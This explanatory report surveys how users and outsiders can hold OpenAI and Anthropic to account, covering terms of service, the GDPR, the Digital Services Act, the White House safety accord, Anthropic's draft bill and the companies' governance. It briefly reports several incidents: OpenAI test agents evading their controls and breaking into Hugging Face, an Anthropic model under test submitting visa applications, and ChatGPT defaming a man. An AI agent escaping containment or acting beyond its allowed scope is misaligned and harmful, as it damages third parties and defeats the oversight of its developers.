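Arbitration is a private procedure with a binding result. Under OpenAI's terms, the two sides first spend up to 60 days trying to settle. Either can then take the case to a single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer. This gives the user a decision-maker from outside the company. Arbitration may well be easier than court for one person with a modest claim, since hearings normally take place by video and OpenAI will not seek its legal costs unless the claim is frivolous.

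But the arbitrator may not have much to enforce. Outside Europe, the terms let OpenAI close an account if it "determines" that the user broke the rules, so a user who proves the company got the facts wrong has not necessarily proved a breach of contract. Under California law, which governs these terms, companies are expected to use such discretion in good faith, but a decision made in good faith can still be wrong. A European court can consider directly whether OpenAI acted reasonably.

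Arbitration also makes it hard for users to act together. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50, but each person can win relief only for themselves. A user who wants a court to order a change that benefits the general public must finish the arbitration first.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) gives the company even more freedom. Anthropic can suspend anyone's access at any time without notice, and it limits its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Where the law permits these limits, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, regardless of how much work was lost with the account.

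Customers can still sue a company over ordinary commercial promises. In June 2026, subscribers to Claude Max, Anthropic's more expensive plan, filed a proposed class action alleging that they got far less usage than Anthropic had advertised (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*). OpenAI's terms outside Europe prohibit its subscribers from bringing class actions.

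### The documents that describe how a model should behave

Claude's constitution sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the constitution as part of the training process. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business that has built a product on the model, then the user's.

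Both companies treat these texts as unfinished. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models on its January 2026 constitution, and committed to developing ways for Claude to flag disagreement. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed the Model Spec on some points where their views differed from it. This was consultation, since OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Neither document gives users a right to propose an amendment and receive a reasoned answer. Anthropic's constitution gives more detail on how the company will hear objections from Claude than on how it will hear them from users.

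Under Anthropic's usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, users can report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or with a thumbs-down button. The policy does not commit Anthropic to replying or correcting the output.

Publicity has worked better. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic agreed in June 2026, only after a backlash, to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. The constitution already contained a similar principle, that Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. But that principle guides the model's replies, and users had no procedure for holding the company's own filtering to it.

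Users would find it difficult to sue over a departure from OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's terms list the other documents that form part of the contract, such as the usage policies and the rules on sharing content, but the list does not include the Model Spec. Anthropic's contract incorporates its usage policy, which restricts the user, and states that Claude is supplied "as is". Showing that a model had departed from the constitution would therefore probably establish a fault in training but not a breach of contract.

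Consumer law may offer a way round this. Under EU rules on digital services, a paid service must have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, and the seller's public statements help determine what those are. A European subscriber could argue that the Model Spec is such a statement. OpenAI could reply that it has openly described the document as a target its models do not yet fully meet.

Abiri would go further and have a legislature, regulator or other recognised public body, rather than the company, adopt the rules for a model. Under this proposal, which Abiri calls public constitutional AI, the body would publish its reasons and revise the rules on a schedule. People could petition for changes, and the body would have to respond. A government that writes a chatbot's rules might use them to suppress criticism. Abiri's conditions, including credible representation and public proceedings,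 would help most in countries where that danger is already small. Claude and ChatGPT also serve many countries at once, and Abiri accepts that few would recognise a single worldwide text, so national rules would have to be added to a common base.

### False statements about a person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and make the company delete the defamatory output and adjust its model.

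The complaint relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies. The regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and it protects anyone the data describes, whether or not they are a customer. People can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. The company must normally respond within a month, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person about the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. A regulator can order a correction or stop the processing, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the companies' own procedures gives individuals anything comparable.

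Correcting personal data in a language model is hard. A company can edit a wrong birth date in a customer database, but a model generates its answers from billions of numerical weights, and no single entry holds the date. In an earlier complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024 over a public figure's wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI had called correction impossible. The company could block answers that mentioned the person, but this would also block everything else about them. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb considered this insufficient because the false information might still be in the model.

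European regulators differ somewhat on whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, so people can demand corrections to a model's outputs but not to the model. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge case by case. If Hamburg is right, a filter that reliably suppresses the false statement may be enough. But if a model does contain the person's data, they have a much stronger claim to have the model changed, and the developer could face expensive retraining.

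OpenAI's terms address inaccuracy by telling users to check ChatGPT's output and forbidding them to use output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, housing or employment. This sensible rule protects people like Holmen if users obey it, but it is a promise from the user to OpenAI. If a landlord rejects an applicant because of something ChatGPT made up, the applicant is not a party to that contract and would need another basis for a claim.

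The GDPR also has a rule on automated decisions that may help some banned users. If a company's fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can usually demand human review, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. A programmer who depends on Claude for a living could try the same argument, although losing one of several competing AI tools is probably less serious than losing the app that supplies all of one's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could also avoid the rule by showing that a person had genuinely considered the ban.

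### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to Abiri's second look, at least for social media. An online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and it may not leave the decision to software alone. The user can then go to a certified dispute body outside the company. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not any chatbot, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its rulings are not binding, but platforms often follow them, Courthouse News reported.

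It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. The act gives these complaint rights only to users of online platforms, which it defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A public forum or a catalogue of user-made chatbots might fit that definition, but a private conversation with Claude does not. OpenAI reports on ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the Sora video generator and its developer forum. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under the act, but does not specify which. Anthropic says the act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai.

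On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to September. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to annual independent audits and give regulators data on request. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027 as the deadline. OpenAI owes these duties to regulators and the public at large. The designation does not by itself give a banned ChatGPT user access to an outside dispute body, because a search engine is not an online platform under the act. Claude has not been designated, and Anthropic put its EU user numbers well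 below the threshold in 2025.

The act also lets any person or organisation report illegal content to the service that hosts it, and the service must tell them what it decided. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form. Its researchers set up an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company did not answer 95% of the reports they then made. This was a small test by a critic of the company, and it is not clear that OpenAI owed a response under the act. The reporting rules cover illegal material that a service stores for its users, but dangerous advice is not always illegal, and a chatbot's advice comes from the company's own model.

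### People without an account

A person who has never used ChatGPT or Claude has no ban to appeal and no contract to enforce. But they also never agreed to arbitration or to a $100 limit on compensation, so they can go straight to court if they have a legal claim. Some relatives of users who came to harm have sued developers, but they have had to bring their cases under laws that mostly predate chatbots.

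Other remedies depend on the kind of harm and the country. A European defamed by a chatbot can use the GDPR. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* page explains that Australians who find intimate images of themselves online can go directly to eSafety, the national online safety regulator, which investigates and helps to get such material removed. A job applicant in the EU may eventually be able to demand an explanation from an employer under the AI Act. Each route begins with something the person can point to, such as a false statement, an image or a rejection letter.

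An OpenAI account would not have helped Hugging Face after the break-in. OpenAI had not banned it or given it a bad answer, and no appeal form covers its objection, which was to how OpenAI had run an internal test. Hugging Face could have complained under the GDPR only about other people's data, if the agents had taken any, and those people would have held the rights.

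## Rules drafted by the companies: the White House pledge and Anthropic's bill

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

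Less than three weeks later, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The accord gives outsiders no new power over developers. The bill would give a government department some new power over them but take some away from the states.

### The four points of the accord

The accord rests on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Its first point commits each company to robust internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

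The Hugging Face incident is an obvious example of what the accord is meant to prevent. But another break-in would not clearly breach it, because the companies promised only to have controls. OpenAI could reply that its controls were robust but failed anyway.

Under the second point, each company empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. How well this works depends largely on how much authority the team gets. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue despite an alert. A team can fail because nobody listens to it or because it makes the wrong decision, and in either case people outside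 the company may not find out until something goes wrong.

The third point brings in independent auditors, and the fourth has an independent committee of each company's board review progress on the controls. Zuckerberg told reporters that the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

The internal team checks the controls, the auditor gives an outside opinion, and the board committee reads the results. If the auditor finds the controls inadequate, the board can order improvements, as it already could before the accord. The accord gives nobody outside the company that power and sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

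### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". The comparison with a constitution is misleading, because American courts can enforce the Constitution against the government, while the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. "Morally binding" is more accurate, since the companies gave their word in public and could lose some reputation, and perhaps the president's goodwill, by breaking it.

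Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Those agencies had their powers before the accord, and they use them against crimes and security threats rather than broken promises. A consumer protection agency might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would then be enforcing consumer law rather than the accord.

Informal pressure from the White House could still matter. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. This prompted the task force's first action (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). By mid-October the task force was telling developers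 to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

A developer that wants government contracts or friendly policies has good reason to heed such a warning. But the administration can overlook a breach as easily as punish it, and a firm in Hugging Face's position has no say in the decision.

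### How the accord was written

Zuckerberg came up with the accord. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, published by the news site Semafor, Gold (2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

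Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico the same day and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta declined to comment to Politico. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

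Zuckerberg had already objected to a more formal proposal, a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. He raised his objections in August, when Trump phoned him. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) attributes this to Business Insider, which cited a senior White House official. Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan.

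According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), the plan for a regulator was still alive in early September, and industry would have run it under either of the two models then being considered. The pledge therefore did not simply replace a regulator. Still, such a regulator might have had the power to punish its members, which the pledge does not provide.

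### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. Soon after the signing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the companies would have to make their commitments more specific (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

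| Point of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | No further step |
| Independent audit | Hire an external auditor | No further step |
| Board oversight | No step yet | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

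These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists can report it. But a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met the deadline, even if the auditor has not yet looked at any models. The companies have no deadline for completing an audit.

The dates are also less firm than they look, because the White House says the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The new controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has yet defined. Each company will set its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply while providing very different levels of protection.

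### Who reads the audit reports

The auditors' reports go to the boards. None of the December commitments requires a company to publish its report, send it to the task force or show it to a firm harmed by the company's models. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum rather than with each one separately. That may save time, but it puts an industry group between the government and any particular company's problems.

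An outsider may ask to see a report. Hugging Face, for example, could write to OpenAI in February to ask what the auditor concluded about its test environments, but OpenAI could decline without breaking any promise in the accord. A company might choose to publish its report, especially if the result is good.

The audits could also help outsiders by producing written reports. A regulator can try to obtain a report with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, and a litigant can ask a court to order its disclosure. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI within days of the signing, as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. An audit that found weak controls before a break-in would be powerful evidence. Companies know this, and their lawyers may try to keep the reports confidential or advise auditors to write down as little as possible.

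### The commitments of 2023

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that they would have outside experts test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, which at least gave outsiders a role. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

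In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The 2026 accord sets stricter terms for internal organisation than the earlier promises did, including a dedicated team and a board committee. But like them, it has the weakness of depending on the companies' willingness to keep it and on the interest of whoever is president.

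### Anthropic's draft bill

A federal law could outlast a change of president. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had quietly pitched a draft AI safety bill to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed this and said the draft put the proposals it had advocated since June into legislative form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

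Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess both a developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, so the report could come more than 72 hours after the first worrying result.

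The draft lets evaluators certify themselves instead of requiring a licence, and it never allows the Commerce Department to set standards for them. This has some merit at the start, because few organisations know how to test an advanced model and a slow licensing system could leave the work undone. But Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a highly critical comparison of the draft with its main rival.

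The public would still have no way to demand information. If the biologist who thinks that a Claude model has crossed a weapons threshold registered as an evaluator, that would not guarantee access to Anthropic, because developers would choose their own evaluators. The biologist could also write to the Commerce Department, which might find the letter useful, but the powers described in the draft belong to evaluators, the department and the courts.

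### What the government would have to prove

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

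Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft has no instruction for the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The department would have to prove that harm, so a judge would hear about it anyway. But a judge who thought that the evidence of danger was strong and the commercial damage was certain would find instructions in the draft to weigh only the commercial damage.

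Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the figures by saying that they came directly from California law. That law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. A high threshold is easier to justify for intervention, because blocking a product is a drastic step. But it would probably have ruled out an order after the Hugging Face incident, unless the department could show that something far worse was about to happen. The agents had evaded OpenAI's controls, but the known damage was far below $1 billion and nobody died.

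Cimino compared the procedure with the way American law handles urgent dangers at work or from chemicals, and argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He thinks a dangerous model should be taken down before the case is argued in court, because some mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible. He also accepts that officials could abuse the power or use it as a threat. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing might meet both concerns, and Cimino said he wanted courts to be able to act quickly.

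### The state laws it would override

The draft would override state laws that specifically govern frontier AI (the most advanced models), including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children and whistleblowers, and people could still sue for damages under the states' general liability law.

This matters to outsiders because SB 53 lets California fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. If Congress overrode that part of the law, the companies' promises would lose one of their few sources of legal force. Anthropic has long argued that Congress should do this only in return for a very strong federal standard, and its critics did not think the draft provided one.

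The draft goes further by trying to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin believes this would make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is today. It is less clear what would happen to a case like LASST's, which asks a Californian court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. LASST relies on a computer crime law that is not specific to frontier AI, but OpenAI would surely argue that an order restricting its models fell under the ban.

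### The rival FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It also requires outside evaluation and overrides largely the same state laws. Hashim says the main differences concern the evaluators and the courts. The FRONTIER Act includes standards and licensing for evaluators, and it has no clause to stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

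Anthropic's draft is better in other respects. Hashim says it has good rules on company security and deals better than the FRONTIER Act with containment failures and the automation of AI research. Containment failed at OpenAI in July. But Obernolte and Trahan prepared their text before most of the summer's incidents, and Anthropic was still offering its draft after them, so it is fair to expect more of Anthropic on this point.

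Hashim's strongest criticism is that, once the bill passed, the Commerce Department could never write standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the states could no longer fill the gap. Only Congress could tighten the rules, and it has struggled for years to pass any. That is a serious defect in a law governing a technology that changed as much as AI did in 2026.

### What Anthropic agreed to change

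After the leak, Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The change on evaluators could answer much of Bullock's objection, because a state could then require qualifications that the federal law did not.

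He was less definite about the rest. He accepted that the bar for blocking "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and offered to keep talking. He thought it was probably time to look at the risk thresholds again. He said the draft left out some of Anthropic's newer ideas, such as those in an essay by Amodei on pacing AI development, because the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

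The critics had won a concession within days, although they had no formal right to one. But most of them were policy specialists with large audiences, and their complaints were about the powers of governments, courts and evaluators. None of the four main criticisms Cimino answered concerned the lack of a way for people harmed by a model to complain.

### The case for letting companies write the first draft

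Companies can move faster than legislatures. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, while Congress was at an impasse. Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy. The accord's speed matters less because it lacked detail, and the companies took another two months to agree on dates. But a legislature would almost certainly not have passed a law in that time.

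Developers also know things that lawmakers do not, such as how agents get out of a test environment and which controls are practical. Anthropic's provisions on containment and automated research probably benefited from this knowledge. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company left something out because it would not work or because it would be inconvenient. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the policy adviser Mark Neely (2026) credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, which is far more useful than a page of voluntary principles. But he also warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet, and that much depends on details such as the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court.

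Voluntary rules can also prepare the way for binding ones, as the companies' safety frameworks did for California's law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues instead that only legal liability and regulation will reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' decisions. A pledge can also delay regulation, particularly when a president who opposes new laws can point to the pledge instead.

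Self-regulatory bodies can have enforcement powers. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). FINRA, the model for the regulator that Zuckerberg questioned in August, is a private organisation, but brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. A customer with a complaint can also force a member firm into arbitration. An AI body with similar powers could give firms like Hugging Face a way to compel an answer, if its rules let people who are not the developer's customers bring claims.

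## Boards, trusts and public benefit status

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body above management meant to protect the company's mission. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most directors. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and one of the charity's committees can stop the release of a model. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

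These arrangements give a few people real power over the developers, but give almost none to a firm like Hugging Face. The main exception is a set of promises OpenAI made in 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because public officials can try to enforce them.

### How the trust elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. They would choose and remove a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. By October 2026 the trustees could name four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

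Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, keeps this arrangement. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has used this power. For example, Anthropic announced that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board in April.

According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about a few major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees some time to act.

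The trust also has to fill its seats to keep its majority on the board. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

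### What the founders' share controls

Anthropic plans to have five classes of stock after the share sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
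| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The founders' one share lets them decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. If every Class A share were voted for a proposal that Anthropic publish its Risk Reports without redactions, the proposal would get 49.9% of the vote, and the founders could defeat it with their share. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

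Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, by Lichtenberg's figures. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their 50.1% of the vote.

Public shareholders could decide a matter if the founders disagreed. When no majority of founders agrees on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The staggered terms would slow any attempt by investors to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

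A good argument for denying shareholders the power to vote out directors is that they then can't punish the directors for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. But the same protection applies if the founders release a model too early.

### Who can change or enforce the trust

Lawyers who had advised Anthropic on its trust explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

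The second provision alarmed some observers. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Four days before the filing, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The trust has no expiry date, but it can be amended, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If that reading is right, the trust can check the founders only while enough employees support it. Employees might well side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, but they would be choosing between their own managers and an outside body, possibly with the value of their shares at stake.

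Some power to override the trust is sensible, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a private agenda, and nobody could otherwise stop them. Anthropic gave this power to insiders, but could have given it to a court or a public official. An outsider, such as a biologist, who thinks the trustees are neglecting their purpose has no recognised way to make them act.

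Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone not bound by the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, KSL reports. How much that protects anyone depends on Delaware law.

### Delaware's balancing rule

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

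Hugging Face has no claim against OpenAI's directors under this rule, even though OpenAI's conduct in July plainly affected it. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company. Only stockholders who own enough shares can sue over how directors balance competing interests.

Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the threshold at "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares". For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of that percentage and shares with "a market value of at least $2,000,000". Stockholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

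Listing greatly reduces the stake that shareholders of a large company need to bring a case. KSL gives Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. If all its shares were worth the same, 2% would cost $30 billion. Once the company is listed, $2 million in shares is enough, or about 0.00013% of its value, so two hundred people with $10,000 each could bring a case together. OpenAI was unlisted and worth about $500 billion when it restructured in October 2025, so the threshold there was about $10 billion. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could have met it, but it was also one of OpenAI's most important business partners.

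An outsider could therefore gain access to the courts by buying shares once a developer is listed. But a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. Hugging Face could not buy shares after a break-in and then bring such a suit over the decision that led to it.

Stockholders who do reach court face a test that is lenient towards directors. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. It would be hard to win a case against directors who had read the safety evidence and still decided to release a model. A judge would ask whether they had balanced the interests at all sensibly, and would not overrule them just because a better balance was possible.

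Public benefit status does more to protect directors than to help outsiders challenge them. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would moderate public debate badly, the price was so high that their duties to shareholders pushed them to sell. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had legal grounds to consider the public too. But they could also decide that selling served the public best, and few outsiders could challenge that decision.

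Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. There is little precedent for this. Publicly traded public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are far smaller than the leading AI developers and whose mistakes are much less dangerous.

Delaware also requires a report on the public benefit, but only to stockholders and only every two years. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) to publish one every year and writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting". The report ends with commentary from the trust. But Anthropic chooses the five goals against which it assesses itself, and readers who think the assessment is too generous cannot demand a correction.

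### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added a business to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove all the company's directors. It also received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time.

The Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic, because it chooses the whole board. It also has a much larger financial interest. A delay that hurts OpenAI's share price reduces the money the Foundation can spend on its charitable work, while Anthropic's trustees have no such fund to protect. The Foundation's directors could therefore believe in good faith that a higher share price serves the mission.

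The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It has more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations to management.

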